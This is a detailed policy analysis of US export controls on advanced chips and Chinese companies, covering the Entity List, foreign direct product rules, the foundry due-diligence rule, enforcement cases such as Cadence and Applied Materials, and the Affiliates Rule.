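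Even a license requirement for "all items subject to the EAR" does not cover published research or most open-source software, which fall outside the regulations. A listing also does not freeze the company's assets or stop Americans from buying its products, unlike the Treasury's strictest sanctions.

A listing still affects sales of advanced chips that already need a license for all of China. If the item and the buyer each trigger a license requirement, BIS applies both review policies and will deny the license if either one calls for denial. So when BIS moved Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case review for China in January 2026, companies listed with a presumption of denial should not have benefited.

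### The Military End-User List

In December 2020 BIS began publishing a separate Military End-User List, which opened with 103 names, 58 of them Chinese and the rest Russian. The same committee decides who goes on both lists, under the same voting rules. Companies can be added to the Entity List for many kinds of conduct, but the Military End-User List is only for organizations that belong to a foreign military or support its work.

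The other big difference between the Entity List and the military end-user rules is which goods need a license. The committee can set the license requirement and review policy for each company on the Entity List, while the regulations fix both in advance for military end users. Sales to military end users need a license only for the items in Supplement No. 2 to part 744, which appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Control Policy*, and BIS normally refuses it. The supplement includes many ordinary computers and microprocessors that fall below the main technology controls, but a seller can still ship EAR99 goods such as furniture without a license.

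The Military End-User List is deliberately incomplete. A seller who knows that an unlisted Chinese company is a military end user needs a license for the same items as if the company were listed, and BIS expects sellers to check. The Entity List gives sellers more certainty because it covers only the companies and addresses that BIS has named. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended it further, but that rule is now suspended.

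### The computing companies BIS has named

BIS added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List on the same day in May 2019. It cited a federal indictment charging Huawei with evading US sanctions on Iran and obstructing justice, so the official grounds had little to do with computing power. Huawei pleaded not guilty and said the listing was in no one's interest and would harm its American suppliers.

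A month later BIS added Sugon, a leading maker of Chinese supercomputers, and four related organizations to the Entity List. BIS said that Sugon had publicly acknowledged military uses and military customers for its machines. It also said that one of the four, the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, belonged to a research institute of the Chinese military. The group also included companies making server processors in partnership with the American chipmaker AMD.

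SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, received a more tailored entry in December 2020. BIS cited China's policy of military-civil fusion and evidence of dealings between SMIC and companies in the military-industrial complex. SMIC had denied any relationship with the Chinese military that September, when BIS sent letters about it to suppliers. Its entry covers all items subject to the EAR, but the presumption of denial applied only to items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometers and below. BIS reviewed other applications case by case. Many machines that can make advanced chips could fall outside the presumption because they can also make older ones.

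In April 2021 the Biden administration added seven more supercomputing organizations to the Entity List. Four were national supercomputing centers, and the others included the chip designer Phytium. BIS said they were building supercomputers for military actors, military modernization or weapons of mass destruction programs. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said supercomputing was vital for developing nuclear and hypersonic weapons.

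BIS gave a much broader reason for listing Biren and Moore Threads in October 2023. The two startups design graphics processors that compete with Nvidia's. BIS's *Entity List Additions* (2023) added them and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 13 Chinese Companies to Entity List* (2023), the concern was that the companies were developing advanced chips that could provide AI capabilities for weapons and high-tech surveillance. Biren objected strongly and said it would ask the US government to reconsider. Moore Threads also protested.

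This explanation is based on what someone could do with the companies' products, whereas for the military university BIS had named two machines and a suspected nuclear use. Almost anyone could use a chip that runs AI software to help a weapons program, so the explanation would apply to any capable Chinese designer of AI chips. BIS was using a restriction on named companies for much the same purpose as the new technology controls it issued the same day.

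BIS applied similar reasoning to companies that develop AI models. In January 2025 it listed Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models, and said the company's AI research was advancing China's military modernization. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would have little effect on its business because it had mastered the core technology itself.

In March 2025 the second Trump administration added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to the Entity List, in a group that also included subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur. BIS cited work on advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for Chinese users with close ties to the military-industrial complex. The academy called itself a private, nonprofit research institution, said the decision lacked a factual basis and asked BIS to withdraw it.

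In the latest case, on November 23, 2026, BIS listed Megaspeed, five related companies and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. All seven entries cover every item subject to the EAR, and license applications face a presumption of denial, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). BIS cited a significant risk that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorized users.

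Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" because Apex had never diverted restricted chips (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). That may be true, but BIS needed only specific facts that pointed to a significant risk, not proof of diversion. It has not published those facts. *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a payment that may have been one of them, an advance of up to nearly $474 million from Apex to Megaspeed in June 2024. A person close to Alibaba said it was a deposit for rented computing power.

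### How a company contests a listing

A listed company can ask BIS to remove or change its entry by writing to the committee's chair with its reasons. It has to show that it has stopped the activities in question and is unlikely to resume them, or that it no longer poses a significant risk. This is difficult if BIS has published only a sentence about its reasons for the listing. The agencies vote on the request under the same timetable as a proposal, and any of them can block removal at the committee stage. BIS must tell the company its decision in writing but does not have to explain it. The company cannot appeal the decision within Commerce.

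The committee is also supposed to look for outdated entries itself. According to a Bureau of Industry and Security FAQ, these reviews are annual.

BIS can remove a company from the list quickly, as it did with units of Arrow Electronics, a large American distributor of electronic parts. In October 2025 BIS listed Arrow units in China and Hong Kong, saying they had helped buyers obtain American components later found in drones flown by Iranian-backed groups. BIS cannot list US persons, but it could list these units because they were foreign companies. Arrow said the units had complied with US export rules. Later that month, Arrow announced that BIS would remove them and had allowed them to resume business in the meantime. BIS formally removed them in November, the only removal between January 2025 and June 2026 that Miller & Chevalier mention.

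The speed of the reversal suggests that BIS could have learned the important facts by asking Arrow before acting. A warning could help a guilty company stockpile or hide evidence, which is a good reason not to warn most suspects. That reason was weaker here because Arrow's parent was an American public company with a great deal to lose. Few Chinese companies could expect to reach BIS officials so easily or to get an answer within weeks.

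Courts offer listed companies little help. The leading case, *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo*, concerns a cotton-spinning company in Xinjiang owned by the Hong Kong shirtmaker Esquel. BIS listed the company in July 2020 over the alleged forced labor of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. Esquel denied using forced labor and sued a year later. A district judge refused to suspend the listing, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that decision in July 2022.

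Because ECRA rules out ordinary judicial review, Esquel had to argue that BIS had acted entirely outside its legal powers by violating a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, not just that the evidence was weak. Esquel claimed that ECRA allowed listings over dangers such as weapons and terrorism, but not over human rights. The judges noted that the statute's policy statement includes protecting human rights, and found no clear limit that BIS had violated. They didn't decide whether the company had used forced labor.

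The result might have been different under ordinary court review. In January 2021 the Defense Department put the phone maker Xiaomi on a separate list of alleged Chinese military companies, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. Xiaomi was able to challenge the department's evidence, which included a state award to its founder and its plans to invest in 5G and AI. A judge found the evidence inadequate and suspended the designation that March, and the department dropped it two months later.

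Alibaba has promised to pursue "all legal avenues" for Apex. The obvious one is a request to the committee. In court, Alibaba would probably have to argue that Congress never allowed BIS to list a company because of a risk of diversion, which looks like a harder argument than Esquel's. It could also make a constitutional claim, but such claims are difficult for foreign companies with no property or presence in the United States.

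### The pace of additions

Reuters reported in April 2024 that the Biden administration had added 319 Chinese entities to the list, compared with 306 during the whole first Trump administration. BIS added another 140 entities, most of them Chinese, that December. These totals count legal entities, so the number of separate businesses is smaller. For example, the listing of Biren and Moore Threads counts as 13 additions, though it targeted two companies.

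Koren and Spicher (2026) calculate in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* that BIS added names every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. The second Trump administration started at a similar pace. Miller & Chevalier counted 82 additions from all countries in March 2025, 32 in September and 29 in October. By June 26, 2026, BIS had gone eight months without adding anyone, its longest break since 2008. It added the seven companies in the Megaspeed group that November.

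Koren and Spicher argue that such breaks weaken the list because buyers evading it keep turning to new intermediaries. The argument is strong for smuggling networks, which can replace a blocked trading company within weeks. It applies less to a company like SMIC, whose large factories have known addresses. The number of additions is therefore a poor measure of how strict the policy is. Listing one large chipmaker may have more effect than listing fifty trading companies, and companies already listed remain restricted even in a year with few additions.

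### What naming a company can and cannot do

The Entity List works best for goods that are too common to control for a whole country. Requiring a license for every ordinary server going to China would disrupt much harmless trade, but BIS can require one for servers going to a single military university.

A listing also warns sellers about a company, and they have strong reasons to pay attention. By late June 2026, six of that year's seven US export enforcement actions had involved Entity List violations, according to Koren and Spicher. Some sellers act before the government does. Nvidia, which didn't need a vote of several departments, put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list 17 months before BIS acted.

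The low standard of evidence makes it easier for BIS to justify listing a company, but it makes mistakes more likely. A company that BIS lists by mistake has few ways to correct the record. Publishing more of the evidence would help, although some of it comes from intelligence sources that the government wants to protect.

Departments must agree on a listing, which can also delay it for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Until it is listed, the company can keep buying anything that does not otherwise need a license.

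The list also depends on how far US law reaches. Biren designed its processors in Shanghai, and TSMC made them in Taiwan. Stopping American shipments to Biren would not have been enough to keep those chips from it, so BIS also had to bring production in Taiwan under US rules.

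## Reaching chips made abroad with American technology

Most advanced AI chips are made outside the United States, mainly by the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes Nvidia's processors. If BIS could control only shipments from the United States, a Chinese buyer could get around both a chip threshold and an Entity List entry by ordering from Taiwan. BIS therefore claims authority over some foreign-made goods because they contain American parts or were made with American technology.

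### American parts in foreign products

The de minimis rule covers foreign-made goods that contain US parts. The seller adds up the value of the parts that would themselves need a license for the destination country, then divides the total by the value of the finished product. For China, the product falls under US rules if the result exceeds 25 percent. The limit is 10 percent for a few countries such as Iran and North Korea.

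Suppose a German company sells a laboratory instrument to a Chinese customer for $100,000. If controlled American parts account for $20,000 of that, or 20 percent, the de minimis rule leaves the instrument outside US control. If they account for $30,000, the instrument is subject to US rules, and the company must check whether it needs a license. American parts that could go to China without a license normally do not count, even if they make up most of the machine. For some sensitive goods, BIS has set no minimum, so a single American part can be enough to make the product subject to US rules.

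This calculation applies only to goods made abroad, since goods made in the United States remain under US rules wherever they go. A mistake about where its equipment was made cost Applied Materials, the American maker of chip equipment, about $252 million in February 2026. After BIS put one of the company's customers on the Entity List, Applied Materials moved the assembly and testing of some partly American-made equipment to South Korea, according to Miller & Chevalier. Its compliance staff asked whether the Korean work had "substantially transformed" the equipment, a test that customs officials use to decide where an import comes from but that does not appear in the export regulations. The staff treated the equipment as Korean and applied the de minimis rule, but BIS considered it American.

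The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the value of the sales, so the sales were worth about $126 million. The Congressional Research Service had reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether Applied Materials sold equipment to SMIC through a Korean subsidiary. If Applied Materials' reading of the rules had been right, any American toolmaker could have avoided Entity List restrictions by finishing its machines in another country.

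The de minimis rule does little to control processors from TSMC because a finished chip contains hardly any American parts, even though it is made partly with American machines.

### A test of product and buyer

The foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with American technology, even if they contain no American parts. A product is subject to US rules if it meets two conditions. It must be made with specified US technology or software, or in a factory whose major equipment was made with it, and it must be going to a buyer or destination that the rule covers. The seller then checks whether the sale needs a license.

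Almost any advanced chip meets the product condition. McGuire (2025), a former White House official, told a House subcommittee in *Protecting the Foundation* that five companies hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment. Three of them, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, are American. The other two, ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, depend on components for their advanced machines that only American firms make. McGuire concluded that no one can make chips without US technology. The rule's reach therefore depends mainly on which buyers and destinations BIS writes into it.

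BIS began with one buyer, Huawei. In May 2020 it applied the rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's own designs. Huawei could still buy standard chips designed by others, so BIS extended the rule to those in August. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

The Huawei version also covers goods that have little to do with computing power. In June 2026 BIS fined the German engineering company Bosch about $36 million over sensors and automotive software made by two of its German subsidiaries. According to Miller & Chevalier, the subsidiaries used chipmaking equipment and microcontrollers that were derived from US technology and counted as major components of their plants. Bosch knew that Huawei or its affiliates would use the products, so it needed US licenses to supply them from Germany. BIS found that Bosch's small US export control team lacked the expertise and resources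 to deal with the new rule in 2020. Bosch reported the violations itself, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute.

In October 2022 BIS added two versions of the foreign direct product rule on the same day. The first applied to foreign-made goods for certain companies and institutions on the Entity List, most of them involved in supercomputing. The second covered any chip above the new performance threshold that was going to China, whoever the buyer was. When BIS listed Biren and Moore Threads a year later, it applied the first version to them too.

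The two versions overlap, but a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) needs different information to comply with each. It has to know how powerful the finished chip will be for the version covering advanced chips, and who the customer really is for the version covering named companies. The version for named companies can also cover weaker chips.

In December 2024, BIS brought certain foreign-made chipmaking machines under US rules if they were going to China, and applied a further version of the rule to 16 named Chinese entities. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a survey by the Washington research center CSIS, explains that the rule covered foreign equipment containing any amount of US-origin chips. "US-origin" included chips made with American machines, which by CSIS's reading meant practically every chip in the world. A Korean machine could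 fall under US rules because of an ordinary controller chip inside it.

The memory control issued at the same time also applies to South Korean producers and left them no uncontrolled alternative to sell. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), BIS believed the limit covered all high-bandwidth memory stacks then in production.

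| Version | Foreign-made goods | Buyer or destination | Attaches to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 2020 | Chips and many other goods | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Names |
| Listed computing firms, October 2022 | Chips and many other goods | Supercomputing organizations and, from 2023, designers such as Biren | Names |
| Advanced computing, October 2022 | Chips above the threshold and computers containing them | China at first, more countries from 2023, the world from 2025 | Technology |
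| Chipmaking equipment, December 2024 | Specified machines | China and other countries under a US arms embargo | Technology |
| Listed chipmaking entities, December 2024 | A further range of chipmaking equipment | 16 Chinese entities | Names |

The AI Diffusion Rule introduced the worldwide scope of US controls on advanced chips. BIS kept that scope when it formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. An AI chip from Taiwan can therefore be subject to US rules whatever its destination, although shipments to many countries do not require a license.

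### Sophgo's orders from TSMC

In October 2024 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, found that TSMC had made a main computing component of Huawei's Ascend AI processors. US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. The order had come from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was not on the Entity List.

According to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026), Sophgo ordered the components in 2023 and 2024 as if they were for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. The letter cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that TSMC made about $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, and says Huawei obtained millions of chips this way. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, and TSMC stopped working with other customers over similar concerns. In August 2026 TSMC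 still faced a possible penalty of $1 billion.

BIS already had rules against these sales. The Huawei version of the foreign direct product rule covered the true buyer, and the threshold covered powerful chips going to any company in China. But TSMC relied on its customer to say who would use the chips and how powerful they were, so a customer that lied about both could evade both controls.

### The foundry rule

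In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that relied less on customers' claims about their chips. BIS gave several reasons why a foundry might not know what it was making. Its contract might forbid it to analyze the customer's design file, and the file alone might not reveal the chip's performance. A customer could also order less powerful chips and hire another company to combine them into a powerful processor. BIS had warned foundries in 2023 to be suspicious of products with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but it later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance threshold.

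The new rule therefore started from facts the foundry could check. It applied to logic chips made with processes of 16 or 14 nanometers and below, and it presumed that they were restricted AI chips. As BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) explains, the foundry or packaging company could overcome this presumption in three ways:

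- An approved or authorized designer attests that the chip is below the performance threshold.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and verifies the number of transistors.
- An approved packaging company verifies the number of transistors.

The basic limit of 30 billion transistors applies to the whole package, so a customer can't get under it by splitting a large processor into several small chips and joining them later.

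BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek, and 24 packaging companies. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China could not qualify, because BIS thought they might come under pressure to give foundries false information. The End-User Review Committee, which decides who goes on the Entity List, also decides who gets approved. The rule is a technology control, but it relies heavily on a list of named companies that the government trusts.

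Authorized designers are companies in Taiwan and certain friendly countries that have not yet gone through this approval. They give the foundry information about themselves and their chips, and the foundry reports it to BIS every three months. The foundry also fills in a questionnaire on matters such as whether the customer appears to be paying too much. Designers first had until April 13, 2026 to apply for approval if they wanted to keep this status. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to December 31, partly to give BIS more time to process applications. A designer that applies can keep the status for only 180 days afterward.

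The foundry rule was also legally vulnerable because it depended on the AI Diffusion Rule, issued a day earlier. The foundry rule presumed that a chip belonged to a restricted class, but the AI Diffusion Rule imposed the worldwide license requirement for that class. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that BIS's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had removed the requirement the foundry rule relied on, so foundries could again make advanced chips for unknown intermediaries in countries such as Singapore or Malaysia.

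John Moolenaar, the House Select Committee's chairman, called the law ambiguous and asked BIS to confirm that the rule still applied. He said that, as far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries were still following it. The law firm Miller & Chevalier considered the rule still in force. The main danger was therefore that a foundry might stop complying and later cite BIS's announcement in its defense.

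Two other members of Congress, Senators Jim Banks and Andy Kim, asked BIS in June 2026 to directly address chip orders that Chinese companies placed through foreign subsidiaries, the Miami Herald reported. They warned that this gap in the controls would undermine every other restriction on China's access to advanced computing.

BIS kept the presumption in its November 2026 rule and made it harder to overcome. According to the Korean trade-press article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), foundries and packaging companies can no longer rely on a transistor count to overcome it if the chip's designer is located in a country of concern, such as China or Russia, or has its ultimate parent there. The same applies to designers in the five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, that the rule newly made subject to AI chip licensing. In all these cases, companies can now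 overcome the presumption only if the designer is approved or authorized.

The change is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up a front company in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips in pieces small enough to pass the transistor count. It also affects honest companies, because smaller designers without approval had relied on that count. A startup in Singapore, for example, may now find it harder to order a chip unrelated to AI. Samsung and five Korean packaging companies, all on the approved list, could lose some of this business.

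Chinese designers are treated more strictly, because they can't join the approved list either. A foreign foundry apparently couldn't overcome the presumption for their advanced logic chips, however few transistors the chips contain. For chips made at foreign foundries, BIS has moved closer to restricting Chinese designers as a group, whereas a performance threshold is supposed to exempt weaker chips.

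### The Ascend guidance

In May 2025 BIS used the foreign direct product rule to discourage people from buying chips that Huawei had already made. BIS reasoned that Huawei's Ascend processors were probably made with American design software or machines, so making and supplying them would have required a license, which Huawei probably lacked. General Prohibition Ten of the regulations bars anyone from buying, selling, using or servicing an item they know is connected to an export violation. A data center in Malaysia could therefore break US law by running Ascend chips, even if no American took part.

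BIS at first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, then removed those words from its press release. The published guidance warned of a risk of violations. China's commerce ministry objected and said that anyone helping to enforce the measure might be breaking Chinese law. A multinational company could therefore face legal trouble in the United States for using the chips and in China for refusing to use them.

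The Sophgo affair supported BIS's reasoning for at least some of the chips. In another letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) cited a TechInsights finding that the critical components of the Ascend 910C came from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. The US government has little power to stop Chinese companies from using Ascend chips in China. The guidance is more likely to influence buyers in other countries, who may depend on American suppliers and cannot easily check how a Huawei chip was made.

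### Why allies match lists of goods more easily than lists of names

The United States would need the foreign direct product rule less if allies imposed the same controls on their own exporters. Allies can restrict types of goods fairly easily. All the allies that CSIS surveyed already control goods on lists agreed through international groups. The most relevant group is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods. Every member, including Russia, must agree before an item is added to the Wassenaar list, and the process can take up to three years. But allied governments can generally add goods to their national lists without waiting for the group.

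The Netherlands and Japan imposed their own export controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, after negotiations with Washington. The Dutch government used an article of European Union law that lets member states, for reasons of public security, control goods that are not on the EU's export control list. Japan used a 1949 foreign trade law to require export licenses for 23 types of this equipment.

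Few allies have the legal means to match the Entity List. CSIS found that the European Union and its members have no ordinary export controls on named buyers and have to use sanctions powers instead. Japan's list covers organizations involved with weapons of mass destruction and some military uses. South Korea and Taiwan can restrict named users, but their powers are narrower than those of the United States. At the time of the survey, no ally had publicly restricted Chinese AI or chip companies by name as the United States had. Taiwan then added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025.

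Politics probably matters as much as law. A government can present a list of restricted machines as a general security measure without mentioning China, but naming SMIC accuses a particular Chinese company and invites retaliation. China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned in 2022 that following American controls would have consequences.

The Dutch and Japanese controls were weaker than the American ones. Japan did not adopt a presumption of denial, and neither government restricted its citizens from helping advanced Chinese factories. McGuire told Congress that allied companies still serviced equipment at SMIC and Huawei plants and could sell those plants less advanced tools that American companies could not. They could also sell most components to Chinese toolmakers. He thought China probably couldn't keep operating its deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit patterns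 on silicon, without ASML's technicians.

The allied controls also came late. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their plans in March 2023, but Japan's controls did not take effect until July and the Dutch controls until September. A *Financial Times* analysis of Chinese customs data, cited by CSIS, found that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment that June and July, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of the 2023 imports came from the Netherlands and Japan.

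If an ally has no foreign direct product rule, its companies can also avoid its export controls by moving production abroad. In 2019 Japan tightened licensing for exports of several chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS, Japanese firms moved production of the chemicals to their Korean subsidiaries, where the Japanese license requirement did not apply.

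### Objections to American jurisdiction

European governments have objected to this kind of American control for decades. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment made with American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments argued that this violated international law, and several told their companies to honor their contracts. Reagan lifted the restrictions within months.

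The dispute over ASML has been milder. In October 2023 BIS set the de minimis limit at zero for certain lithography machines going to advanced Chinese factories, which put two older ASML models under US control. Dutch members of parliament questioned whether Washington should be making that decision. In September 2024 the Netherlands introduced its own license requirement for the two models, so ASML had to apply to the Dutch government to export them. The Netherlands accepted a restriction on the machines but wanted to decide on the licenses itself.

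BIS has used exemptions to encourage allies to adopt equivalent controls. It exempted key allies, including Japan and the Netherlands, from its December 2024 equipment rules. South Korea did not receive an exemption, though it could gain one by adopting equivalent controls. McGuire wants the United States to suspend the exemptions until allies fully match its controls. He argues that American companies otherwise lose sales to foreign rivals while Chinese factories still get the machines.

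His argument is strong for advanced equipment, because ASML and Tokyo Electron can't easily replace their American components. But over time, the threat of US control gives foreign companies a reason to look for other suppliers. BIS would also need help from allied governments to find out what technicians are doing inside a Chinese factory. American officials said in 2022 that their controls would become less effective if other countries did not join. China has given itself similar powers over goods made abroad, according to CSIS. That makes it harder for Washington to object in principle when Beijing uses them.

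Congress has called for stricter controls. In an April 2026 letter, Moolenaar asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to press the Dutch over ASML's reported plans to ship certain advanced lithography systems to China by the end of the year (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes*, 2026). He also asked the State Department to prepare a "unilateral backstop" with Commerce (Moolenaar, 2026).

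Taiwan's economic ministry plans to align local regulations with the foreign direct product rule under a trade agreement with the United States, according to *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026). Taiwanese officials could then enforce similar restrictions on TSMC and the island's server makers under their own law.

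## Subsidiaries, aliases and companies not on the list

American exporters and foreign factories can check a customer's name against the Entity List in minutes, but a listing has traditionally covered only the names and addresses BIS printed in it. A listed company could therefore often keep buying through a subsidiary, a newly founded company or another name. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to listed companies' subsidiaries, but it later suspended the rule. An older rule, still in force, covers every company based in China, listed or not, but only for advanced chips and products that contain them.

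### Where a listing stopped

The Affiliates Rule's text in the Federal Register (2025) describes the "legally distinct" standard that BIS used before the rule. A listing covered the named company and any branch in the same country that was legally part of it, even if the branch used a different name. It did not cover a separately incorporated subsidiary, even one that the listed company wholly owned. For all but three entries, the restrictions also applied only to the company's locations in the country it was listed under. In BIS's example, a company listed under China has a sales office in Malaysia. Sellers could supply that office without a license unless BIS had also listed the office or there was information that the goods were for the Chinese company.

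Inspur, a large Chinese server and cloud computing company, benefited from this standard for two years. BIS listed the parent, Inspur Group, in March 2023 but not its subsidiaries. Chip companies and their advisers then tried to work out whether they had to stop supplying the subsidiaries, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US adds Chinese entities to export restrictions list, including Inspur units* (2025). Under the legally distinct standard, they generally did not have to.

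BIS added six of the subsidiaries in March 2025, five under China and one under Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) accused them of acquiring or trying to acquire American goods for supercomputer projects of the Chinese government or military. It also applied the foreign direct product rule to them. The entry for one subsidiary, Inspur Electronic Information Industry, gives eight other names and 19 addresses. Three of the addresses are 1036 Inspur Road, 1036 Wave Road and 1036 Langchao Road, all in Jinan. These are probably the same place, since Langchao is Inspur's Chinese name and means "wave".

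The same notice added Nettrix, which BIS said had provided significant manufacturing capabilities to the supercomputer maker Sugon. Sugon had been on the list since 2019, so for nearly six years Nettrix could buy ordinary American components more freely than Sugon could. The Sinocism newsletter article *US closes some tech export control* called Nettrix an "effective cutout" for Sugon and asked why the Biden administration had not closed such well-known loopholes.

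### Honor and the factories linked to Huawei

A listed company can also sell a business to free it from the restrictions. In November 2020 Huawei sold Honor, its second smartphone brand, to a consortium backed by the Chinese government. The Congressional Research Service reports that Huawei transferred some of its research teams and advanced design capabilities to the new company. BIS never listed Honor, which could again license technology and work with American and other foreign firms.

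Whether this was a loophole depends on the purpose of the Huawei listing. Huawei had to give up a major business, so the listing succeeded if BIS wanted to deprive the company of revenue and products. But if the aim was to keep American technology from Huawei's former engineers, it partly failed, because some of them regained access by changing employers.

The factories that make Huawei's chips are a more serious omission. Huawei obtained some components of its Ascend AI processors from TSMC through Sophgo, but some experts cited by the Congressional Research Service say it also made Ascend chips at Chinese factories that BIS knew about and did not list. As of September 2025, these factories and other companies tied to Huawei faced weaker controls than Huawei itself. The country-wide controls on chipmaking equipment still applied to them, but sellers could supply them with many less specialized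 goods without a license.

Unlisted companies can also buy for listed ones. BIS accused some of the Chinese firms it listed in September 2025 of providing controlled chipmaking equipment to SMIC, which had been on the list since 2020.

### New names and false names

A listing still applies to a company that changes its name, but a seller who searches the list for the new name will not find it. BIS listed Tenco Technology Company in 2019 for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons. Koren and Spicher report that Tenco later took names that seemed unrelated to the old one, and that BIS had to change the entry in 2022 and again in 2024. A seller who dealt with Tenco under a new name before BIS added that name could still have broken the law. BIS enforces Entity List requirements under strict liability, so a seller can be liable without knowing who the buyer was, although BIS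 considers knowledge when it sets the penalty.

Staff at Cadence Design Systems, a California company that makes chip design tools, knew that one of their customers was on the list. From 2015 to 2020, Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary supplied the National University of Defense Technology, a military university that BIS had listed in February 2015, under the name Central South CAD Center. *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, sets out what the company admitted. Cadence's export control officer emailed staff about the listing the day it took effect. Three months later, the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer by its alias in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because "the subject [was] too sensitive". Employees installed design hardware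 on the university's campus in Changsha, and university personnel downloaded software from Cadence's websites. Some employees in China hid the customer's identity from the company's compliance staff.

Cadence made at least 59 such exports before it ended its relationship with the CAD center in September 2020. The next month, it let the center transfer its contracts to Phytium, the chip designer, which was not yet on the Entity List. Some Cadence employees regarded Phytium and the CAD center as effectively the same organization. Cadence kept supplying software and technology to Phytium until February 2021, two months before BIS listed Phytium.

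In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy to violate export controls. The Justice Department's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025) puts the total penalties at more than $140.6 million. That was about three times the value of the sales, which Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, gives as $45.3 million. Some accounts give a total of $213 million because they add the criminal penalties of nearly $118 million to the civil penalties of more than $95 million, without subtracting the part of each payment that the two agencies credited against the other.

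Existing law was strong enough to punish Cadence, but the evidence was unusually good because employees had written down that they knew who the customer was. Prosecutors would find it much harder to bring a criminal case against a seller whose customer had successfully hidden its identity with an alias.

### The Affiliates Rule

The Affiliates Rule took effect on September 29, 2025. It applied Entity List restrictions to any foreign company that was at least 50 percent owned, directly or through other companies, by one or more listed companies. It did the same for companies owned by those on the Military End-User List and by certain companies under Treasury sanctions. Listings would also apply in every foreign country, which would have covered the sales office in Malaysia.

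Suppose an unlisted server maker in Vietnam has two listed Chinese shareholders, one with 30 percent and the other with 25 percent. Neither has a majority, but the rule adds their stakes:

30 + 25 = 55 percent

The server maker is therefore subject to Entity List restrictions, even if the two shareholders have no connection to each other. Suppose the first shareholder's entry covers all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial, while the second shareholder's entry covers only goods on the control list, with case-by-case review. The first shareholder's stricter terms apply to the server maker, even if that shareholder holds the 25 percent stake.

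If the server maker owns half of a software company, the rule covers that company too, because the server maker is itself subject to the restrictions and its 50 percent stake is enough to extend them. BIS does not multiply the stakes along the ownership chain, which would give the listed shareholders a combined interest of only 27.5 percent in the software company.

Companies can restructure to fall below an ownership threshold, as Nvidia designed chips to fall below the chip thresholds. If the second shareholder cut its stake from 25 to 19 percent, the total would fall to 49 percent and the rule would no longer cover either company. BIS tried to limit this by telling sellers to treat a large minority stake or shared board members as a warning sign. The End-User Review Committee could still list a company by name even if its listed owners held less than half of it. BIS asked the public whether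 the threshold should be lower.

A company covered by the rule could ask the committee to exclude it by changing its owner's entry, but any change to an entry requires a unanimous vote. For about the first two months, a temporary license allowed sales to covered companies in certain allied countries and to joint ventures with American or allied partners.

### When the seller cannot find the owners

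The rule was hardest on sellers whose customers had unclear ownership. Sellers who knew that a customer had a listed owner had to find out how much that owner held. If they could not, they needed a license or an applicable exception. The license application had to name the listed owner and explain how the seller had tried to establish the percentage and why it had failed. BIS would treat the customer as if it were covered, under the strictest terms that applied to the owner. If BIS found during its review that listed companies held less than half, it would return the application and say that the sale needed no license.

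A seller that knew of no listed owner did not have to apply for a license, but it could still be strictly liable for the sale if listed companies turned out to own half of the customer.

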